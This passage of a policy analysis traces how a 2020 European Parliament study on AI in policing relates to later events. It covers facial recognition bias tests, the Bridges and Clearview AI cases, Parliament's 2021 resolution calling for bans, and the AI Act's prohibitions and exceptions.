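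Richardson, Schultz and Southerland (2019) explain in *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report*, which González Fuster cites, that the judge limited the ruling in T.K.'s favour to that one case. Later judges in the same court went back to admitting SAVRY scores over the defence's objections. The general rules on expert evidence don't apply at sentencing, so T.K. got a hearing only because the judge chose to hold one.

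SAVRY is not AI in any ordinary sense, and both cases are American. González Fuster cites a 2018 assessment that judges in European criminal trials very rarely used predictive tools. The cases still help to interpret Article 47 of the Charter, on effective remedies and fair trials. They suggest that a right to see one's data isn't enough without access to the method and a real chance to have the score excluded.

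### Testing facial recognition for bias

Facial recognition can confirm a claimed identity, as when a passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport. It can also identify an unknown person by comparing one face with many stored ones. The risk of a false match is greater when identifying an unknown person because each search involves many comparisons.

*Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (Science & Technology in Policing, 2023) distinguishes three ways British police use facial recognition to identify people. In live recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. In a retrospective search, officers compare a picture from an earlier event with stored photos. Officers can also photograph someone in front of them and run a search on the spot. In each case the software calculates how similar two faces are and reports a match if the score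 is above a threshold, which someone has to set. A lower threshold finds more suspects but produces more false matches.

On bias, González Fuster cites *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, grouped the faces by skin type and gender, and tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

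The test required the products to classify faces as male or female, not to identify people, so it doesn't show how often police software would confuse one woman with another. González Fuster describes the task correctly, but in only one sentence. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the paper prompted the US standards institute NIST to start measuring differences between demographic groups.

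Much more direct evidence about police searches came in December 2025. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) covers independent tests of the Cognitec algorithm that British forces use to search the Police National Database. The journalist Tom Quinn reports false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. At these rates, in 10,000 searches per group for people who aren't in the database, the software would suggest at least one wrong person about 4 times for white people and 550 times for Black people.

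These figures came from 2020 software set to a low threshold. But police forces had successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The ICO said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

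Bias on this scale can be avoided. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the Home Office bought a replacement from Idemia, which in tests found every person who was in the database and produced no false positives for any group at suitable thresholds. Across the industry, vendors have become closer in accuracy when searching for one face among many, according to *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026). But *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that demographic differences persist in NIST's tests of confirming identity.

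An accurate facial recognition system can still be of little use. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 on a live trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Improving the software would not settle whether scanning so many people for so little result is proportionate.

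### The Bridges case

South Wales Police used live facial recognition to scan crowds in Cardiff for people on watchlists. Ed Bridges, a local resident, believed the cameras had captured him while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. González Fuster reports the High Court's detailed 2019 ruling that this use of the technology was lawful.

On 11 August 2020, just after the study came out, the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on three grounds:

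- The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The interference with private life therefore lacked a proper legal basis.
- The police had based their data protection impact assessment on the mistaken view that they weren't infringing this right.
- They hadn't done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as Britain's public sector equality duty required. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential.

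The judges did not find that the software was biased. They also rejected the argument that scanning Bridges had been disproportionate, because the effect on him was small. The police could therefore resume scanning once they had written clearer rules and checked the software for bias, and they later did so.

González Fuster couldn't have known the outcome of the appeal, but this passage now needs correcting. The appeal ruling supports her argument more than the original ruling did. It confirms that general policing powers may be too vague for live facial recognition, and it shows that courts can enforce that limit without a special law on AI.

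### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that collects photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them. A police officer can upload a picture of an unknown person and receive photographs of similar faces, with links to where they appeared online. González Fuster cites February 2020 press reports, based on leaked documents, that thousands of agencies, companies and individuals, including some in Europe, had contracts with the company.

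The study's strongest evidence is a June 2020 letter from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The board doubted that any EU or national law gave police a basis for using such a service. It saw a fundamental difference between searching an official database and sending personal data from an investigation to a private company with its own mass collection of faces.

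Later decisions largely supported this. In February 2021 the Swedish authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor because staff had used Clearview without authorisation. It applied the national law that implements the Law Enforcement Directive, so the directive did restrain the police in this case. Authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

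Regulators have found it harder to control Clearview than to control its police customers in Europe. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that EU data protection law applies to it. In 2023, a British tribunal cancelled a £7.5 million fine from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) because the company served foreign law enforcement bodies. A higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the ICO did have jurisdiction.

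### Police data analysis in the EU since 2020

The study has fewer details on how police inside the EU analyse data. In *Law and Policy on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the criminal justice campaign group Fair Trials found that facial recognition was the AI tool that European security forces used most. Spain was experimenting with software to find suspects among stored photographs, and the German state of Saxony had authorised facial recognition on roads near its borders. Belgium was planning i-Police, a system costing about €300 million that would search police and other official databases together, and two local Belgian forces were already working on predictive policing.

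The group looked mainly at what the law allowed, so its survey can't show how often police used these tools or how well they worked. Its list for France also includes conventional fingerprint and DNA databases.

In Germany the main dispute is over software, some of it from the American company Palantir, that links separate police databases. An officer investigating a burglary might use it to connect a phone number in one file with a car in another and an address in a third. Such analysis can include data about witnesses, victims and others whom nobody suspects, even when it involves no prediction. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the provisions that allowed it in Hesse and Hamburg, because they permitted serious intrusions without requiring a sufficiently concrete danger.

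The court didn't prohibit the technology. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, reported in September that the federal government and the states were creating new regulations for it. She considers these tools usually high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but thinks it is still unclear in many respects how far the German constitution lets police go.

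## From the study's recommendations to Parliament's call for bans

González Fuster ended the study with six recommendations, none of which was a ban. Fifteen months later Parliament called for several bans. A parliamentary committee had requested the study, but the dates and the wording suggest that most of the bans came from other sources.

### The six recommendations

She recommended that EU lawmakers:

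1. examine how well existing law protects people in policing, including national laws and their enforcement, instead of looking only at the GDPR
2. design AI rules with policing in mind from the start, because exemptions for the police could otherwise cancel out a general framework
3. consider special rules for certain practices
4. clarify how ethics guidelines relate to legal rights
5. require more transparency and oversight in EU-funded AI research
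6. watch closely what governments did with data during the Covid-19 pandemic

She wrote that facial recognition, and above all live facial recognition in public spaces, demanded urgent attention "and possibly a specific response". She warned lawmakers not to let it distract them from other practices, and supported calls for rules on all algorithmic decisions in law enforcement. She came closest to proposing a ban when she called it logical that people at a Brussels workshop in February 2020 had agreed that some extremely high-risk uses needed red lines, but she didn't say where to draw them.

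For her most practical suggestion, on secrecy, she cites Council of Europe guidelines under which authorities assess a system's effects on human rights as openly as possible and put anything confidential in a separate appendix that regulators can read. A police force could then publish the error rates of its face-matching software and keep operational details in the appendix.

On Covid-19, she noted that a health worker traces contacts starting from an infected person, while an app records the encounters of everyone who uses it, in case the information becomes useful. The Dutch data protection authority warned that phone location data are hard to make anonymous. In France, the authorities used drones to enforce the lockdown and argued that they weren't collecting personal data, since officers only watched the images live. The country's highest administrative court disagreed in May 2020, because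 the drones could fly low enough to show people in detail.

Her worry that pandemic data could reach the police proved reasonable. In late 2021, police in the German city of Mainz obtained restaurant visitors' details from the contact-tracing app Luca while investigating a man's death, although the law didn't allow it.

### Who wrote the report, and when

Tudor Ciuhodaru, a Romanian MEP, wrote the first draft of LIBE's report, and Petar Vitanov, from the same political group, steered the report through its final votes. According to eucrim's *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees*, Ciuhodaru's draft already contained a moratorium on police facial recognition, compulsory assessments of the effects on fundamental rights, and mandatory audits.

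| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 June 2020 | Ciuhodaru's draft |
| 29 June 2020 | The EDPS supports a moratorium on biometric recognition in public spaces |
| July 2020 | González Fuster completes the study |
| 20 July 2020 | LIBE members' amendments |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 24 June 2021 | LIBE's compromise text |
| 29 June 2021 | LIBE adopts the report by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions |
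| 6 October 2021 | Parliament adopts the resolution by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions |

The study can't have inspired the draft, because González Fuster lists the draft in her bibliography. It probably had little effect on the amendments either. She cites a news article from 3 July 2020, so MEPs had at most 17 days to read the finished study before the date of their amendments. Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's work, lists 204 amendments by LIBE members and 144 by members of two other committees.

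Vitanov was involved by then, as Parltrack's *Activities of Petar VITANOV related to 2020/2016(INI)* lists 18 amendments, all of which also appear in its list of Ciuhodaru's 24. Agence Europe's *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities* reports that Vitanov had taken over as rapporteur by the time of the committee vote. About 55% of the MEPs who took part supported the text, both in committee and in the full Parliament.

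The European Parliament's resolution does not mention the study, though it cites the February 2020 hearing, a LIBE visit to the United States that month, the White Paper and the ethics guidelines. MEPs may still have used the study, since they had almost a year to read it while they negotiated the compromise text, but evidence of its influence would have to come from the resolution's wording.

### Where the bans came from

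| | Draft, June 2020 | Study's recommendations, July 2020 | Resolution, October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric recognition in public spaces | Ban on applications that lead to mass surveillance | Urgent attention, possibly a specific response | Ban on processing that leads to mass surveillance; permanent ban on recognising gait, voice and other features |
| Police facial recognition | Moratorium | Same as above | Moratorium on identification, except of crime victims |
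| Private face databases | No ban | No ban | Ban on police use |
| Predictive policing | No ban | General rules on algorithmic decisions | Opposition to predicting who will commit crimes |
| Scoring of citizens | No ban | No ban | Support for a ban on mass scoring |
| Rights impact assessments | Compulsory | As open as possible | Compulsory, and public as far as possible |
| EU-funded research | No specific demand | More transparency and oversight | No funding for projects likely to lead to mass surveillance |

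Most of what MEPs added to the draft appears in the committee amendments of summer 2020. LIBE members proposed a ban on scoring citizens, a ban on police use of private face databases such as Clearview AI's, and two versions of the text opposing predictive policing. The call for a ban on biometric mass surveillance came almost word for word from an amendment in the Legal Affairs Committee. Members of that committee also proposed a ban on using AI to assist judicial decisions, which became a ban on using it to propose them.

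The permanent ban on recognising other bodily features probably came from the data protection authorities. In its June 2020 opinion on the White Paper, the EDPS supported a moratorium on automated recognition in public of faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice, keystrokes and other biometric or behavioural signals. González Fuster cites this opinion, but in her chapter on Covid-19. On 21 June 2021 the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board published a joint opinion on the proposed AI Act, asking for a general ban and repeating the list. Three days later, "gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice" appeared in the same order in the European Parliament's *AI in criminal matters Final version compromises* (2021).

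However, MEPs took faces off the list and dealt with them separately. Oddly, this meant Parliament wanted a permanent ban on recognising people in public by how they walk, but only a moratorium on police identifying them by their faces. Its separate call for a ban on biometric mass surveillance narrows the difference, because it includes facial images. Police could resume facial identification once they met the conditions, unless it amounted to mass surveillance, which MEPs didn't define.

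The moratorium could end only once the technology fully respected fundamental rights and produced unbiased results, the law prevented misuse, and empirical evidence showed that using the technology was necessary and proportionate. Parliament had used some of the same wording in January 2021. Biometric Update's *New European Parliament guidelines for AI and facial recognition invite moratorium consideration* quotes that earlier text, in which MEPs asked the Commission only to assess the consequences of a moratorium and then consider one.

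The paragraph on predictive policing shows signs of compromise. MEPs wrote that forecasts cannot be the only basis for police action, which suggests that forecasts could be one basis among several. A few lines later, MEPs opposed any use of AI to identify people likely to commit a crime.

MEPs also garbled some of the evidence. According to an amendment from July 2020, audits had shown that programmes in Chicago and Los Angeles were discriminatory and didn't work, while police in New York and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told visiting MEPs that they had dropped theirs because they were ineffective. In the final text, the New York and Cambridge police cite discrimination as well as ineffectiveness. MEPs also credited the two cities' switch to community policing with a fall in crime. They offered no evidence for this, although the same paragraph warns against confusing correlation with causation.

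The resolution's final requests are the best evidence that the study had any influence. Parliament promised to commission a study on how countries had implemented the Law Enforcement Directive, and asked the Commission to consider whether police AI needed specific legislation. González Fuster had recommended both kinds of review. But MEPs could have had the idea without her, since one amendment from July 2020 had already urged the Commission to replace the directive with a regulation. Parliament published its study of the directive in December 2022.

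### Lie detection and research funding

iBorderCtrl was a project to develop what it called a smart lie-detection system for the EU's borders. Before a trip, travellers would answer an automated interview in front of their webcam while software analysed 38 "microgestures" in their faces. The EU paid for it through Horizon 2020, its research programme, and the project ran tests in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. Parliament expressed strong concern about the project and pointed out that scientists dispute whether software can read people's emotions or intentions in this way.

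For such research, González Fuster asked for clear transparency requirements, more supervision by the EDPS and better guidance for projects that cross national borders. MEPs instead wanted the Commission to stop funding biometric projects that were likely to result in indiscriminate mass surveillance. Greater openness would help in both cases, because outsiders can't judge whether a project is likely to result in such surveillance without reading its ethics reports.

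Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party MEP who worked on the resolution, had already sued the EU's research agency for access to iBorderCtrl's documents. He won only partial access in December 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in September 2023.

### The objections of the EPP

The main opposition came from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Parliament's largest group. Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police* reports that some EPP members tried to delete the call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance. Parliament rejected their amendments on 5 October 2021. It also kept the paragraphs on predictive policing and the facial recognition moratorium, which other amendments would have changed.

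Critics of the bans wanted to keep useful tools available to the police. In the 2020 committee amendments, some MEPs had argued that predictive policing could make officers more effective and proactive, and that many forces lacked the money and skills to benefit from AI. Parliament accepted part of this argument in the final text, agreeing that AI could help against money laundering, terrorist financing and the sexual abuse of children online, and asking governments to fund police expertise.

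Supporters of the resolution replied that facial recognition had proven ineffective and often led to discriminatory results, according to a statement in MaltaToday's *EPP refuses call to ban public facial recognition systems for policing*. This was a fair argument for a moratorium, but it weakens as the software improves. The resolution also argues that modern criminal law responds to offences and doesn't treat everyone as a potential criminal who needs constant monitoring. This argument is more lasting because it applies to scanning a crowd however accurate the cameras are.

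It applies much less to a detective who compares a picture of a burglar with photographs of convicted offenders. The moratorium covered that search too, and on this point the EPP had the better case, at least for software that had passed independent tests for bias.

Campaigners also claimed some credit. Fair Trials' *MEPs approve report opposing predictive AI* notes that the group called for a ban on using AI to predict criminal behaviour in September 2021. LIBE had already adopted text opposing such predictions by then, so the call may have helped to defend that text in the plenary but can't have been its source.

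Biometric Update's *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban* explains that MEPs had only refused to remove the call for a ban, though news reports sometimes described the vote as a ban itself.

### What the AI Act prohibits

The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the resolution, so the resolution didn't prompt it. The proposal prohibited police from using live biometric identification in public, with exceptions, but it classed systems for predicting individual offending as high-risk rather than prohibiting them.

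In April 2022 Parliament's lead committees published a draft position on the AI Act that added a ban on assessing the risk that an individual will offend. Access Now's *EU Parliament’s Draft Of AI Act* welcomed the ban, but criticised the committees for leaving out predictions about places and groups. In June 2023 Parliament voted for a ban without exceptions on live biometric identification in public. Amnesty International urged it to defend this position in negotiations with the member states, but the governments secured exceptions for the police.

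The EU adopted the final law in 2024, and Article 5 contains the prohibitions. The law allows other police uses but classes many as high-risk, which means developers and users must meet requirements such as checking data quality and ensuring human oversight.

| Parliament's position in 2021 | AI Act |
|---|---|
| Opposed predicting who will commit crimes | Prohibits this if the prediction relies solely on profiling or personality traits |
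| Ban on police use of private face databases | Prohibits AI that builds or expands such databases by untargeted scraping from the internet or CCTV |
| Ban on biometric mass surveillance in public | Prohibits police use of live biometric identification in public, with exceptions |
| Moratorium on police facial identification | No moratorium; searches of recorded footage are high-risk |
| Ban on mass scoring of citizens | Prohibits social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or harms people in an unrelated context |
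| Ban on AI that proposes judicial decisions | High-risk |
| Concern about lie detection at borders | High-risk |
| Rights assessments public as far as possible | Public bodies must assess high-risk systems and notify a regulator, but needn't publish the full assessment |

The word "solely" makes the ban on crime prediction much narrower than Parliament wanted. Police may not use software to rate a man as a likely burglar based only on his age, nationality and debts. But they may use it to support an officer's assessment of whether he was involved in a burglary, if objective facts already link him to the crime. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts of where burglaries will happen, so it doesn't stop the feedback loop in police patrols.

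The ban on scraping is aimed at companies like Clearview AI. Its wording covers AI systems that create or expand a database, but it is less clear whether it stops police from searching an existing one. Parliament's proposed ban would have covered such searches directly.

Police may use live identification in public only when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
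- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in serious crimes on a fixed list, such as murder and armed robbery, with a maximum sentence of at least four years

National law must also permit the use, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use. If police think someone who has abducted a child will take a train, for example, they could scan faces at the station, but they couldn't do this to catch shoplifters. In an emergency, they could start scanning before getting approval, as long as they applied for it within 24 hours.

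Campaigners can reasonably object that the police must install the cameras and software before an emergency and could later misuse them. But the limits on each use are much stricter than those under the general policing powers that the British court found inadequate in the Bridges case.

The AI Act also doesn't cover everything in the resolution. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so it wouldn't have stopped the EU from funding iBorderCtrl. Parliament later reversed its position on adding facial images to Prüm, the network through which EU police forces compare DNA and fingerprints. In 2021 it urged the Commission not to add them unless there was solid evidence that they were reliable enough. In 2024 Parliament and the Council adopted a regulation that added them.

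### The rules in late 2026

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk police systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, police can use crime predictions that don't rely solely on profiling, search recorded footage for faces and try out lie detectors without meeting the Act's requirements on data quality, human oversight and rights assessments. The Law Enforcement Directive still applies, with the weaknesses that González Fuster described. The EU's own large databases, such as ETIAS, have until the end of 2030 to comply with the Act.

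Because live facial recognition needs a national law, much of the argument has moved to the member states. In Italy, the argument dates from April 2021, when the data protection authority rejected SARI Real Time, a live system that the interior ministry wanted for the police. It found no adequate legal basis for the system and warned that it could lead to mass surveillance. That December, Italy suspended the installation of facial recognition cameras in public places, and later extended the suspension to the end of 2025. The suspension was weaker than the one MEPs had wanted, because police could still use the technology with the authority's approval.

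In September 2025 Italy passed an AI law that instructed the government to draw up rules for the police. The dispute there is over whether police should have live facial recognition at all, and how fully Italian law should use the AI Act's exceptions.
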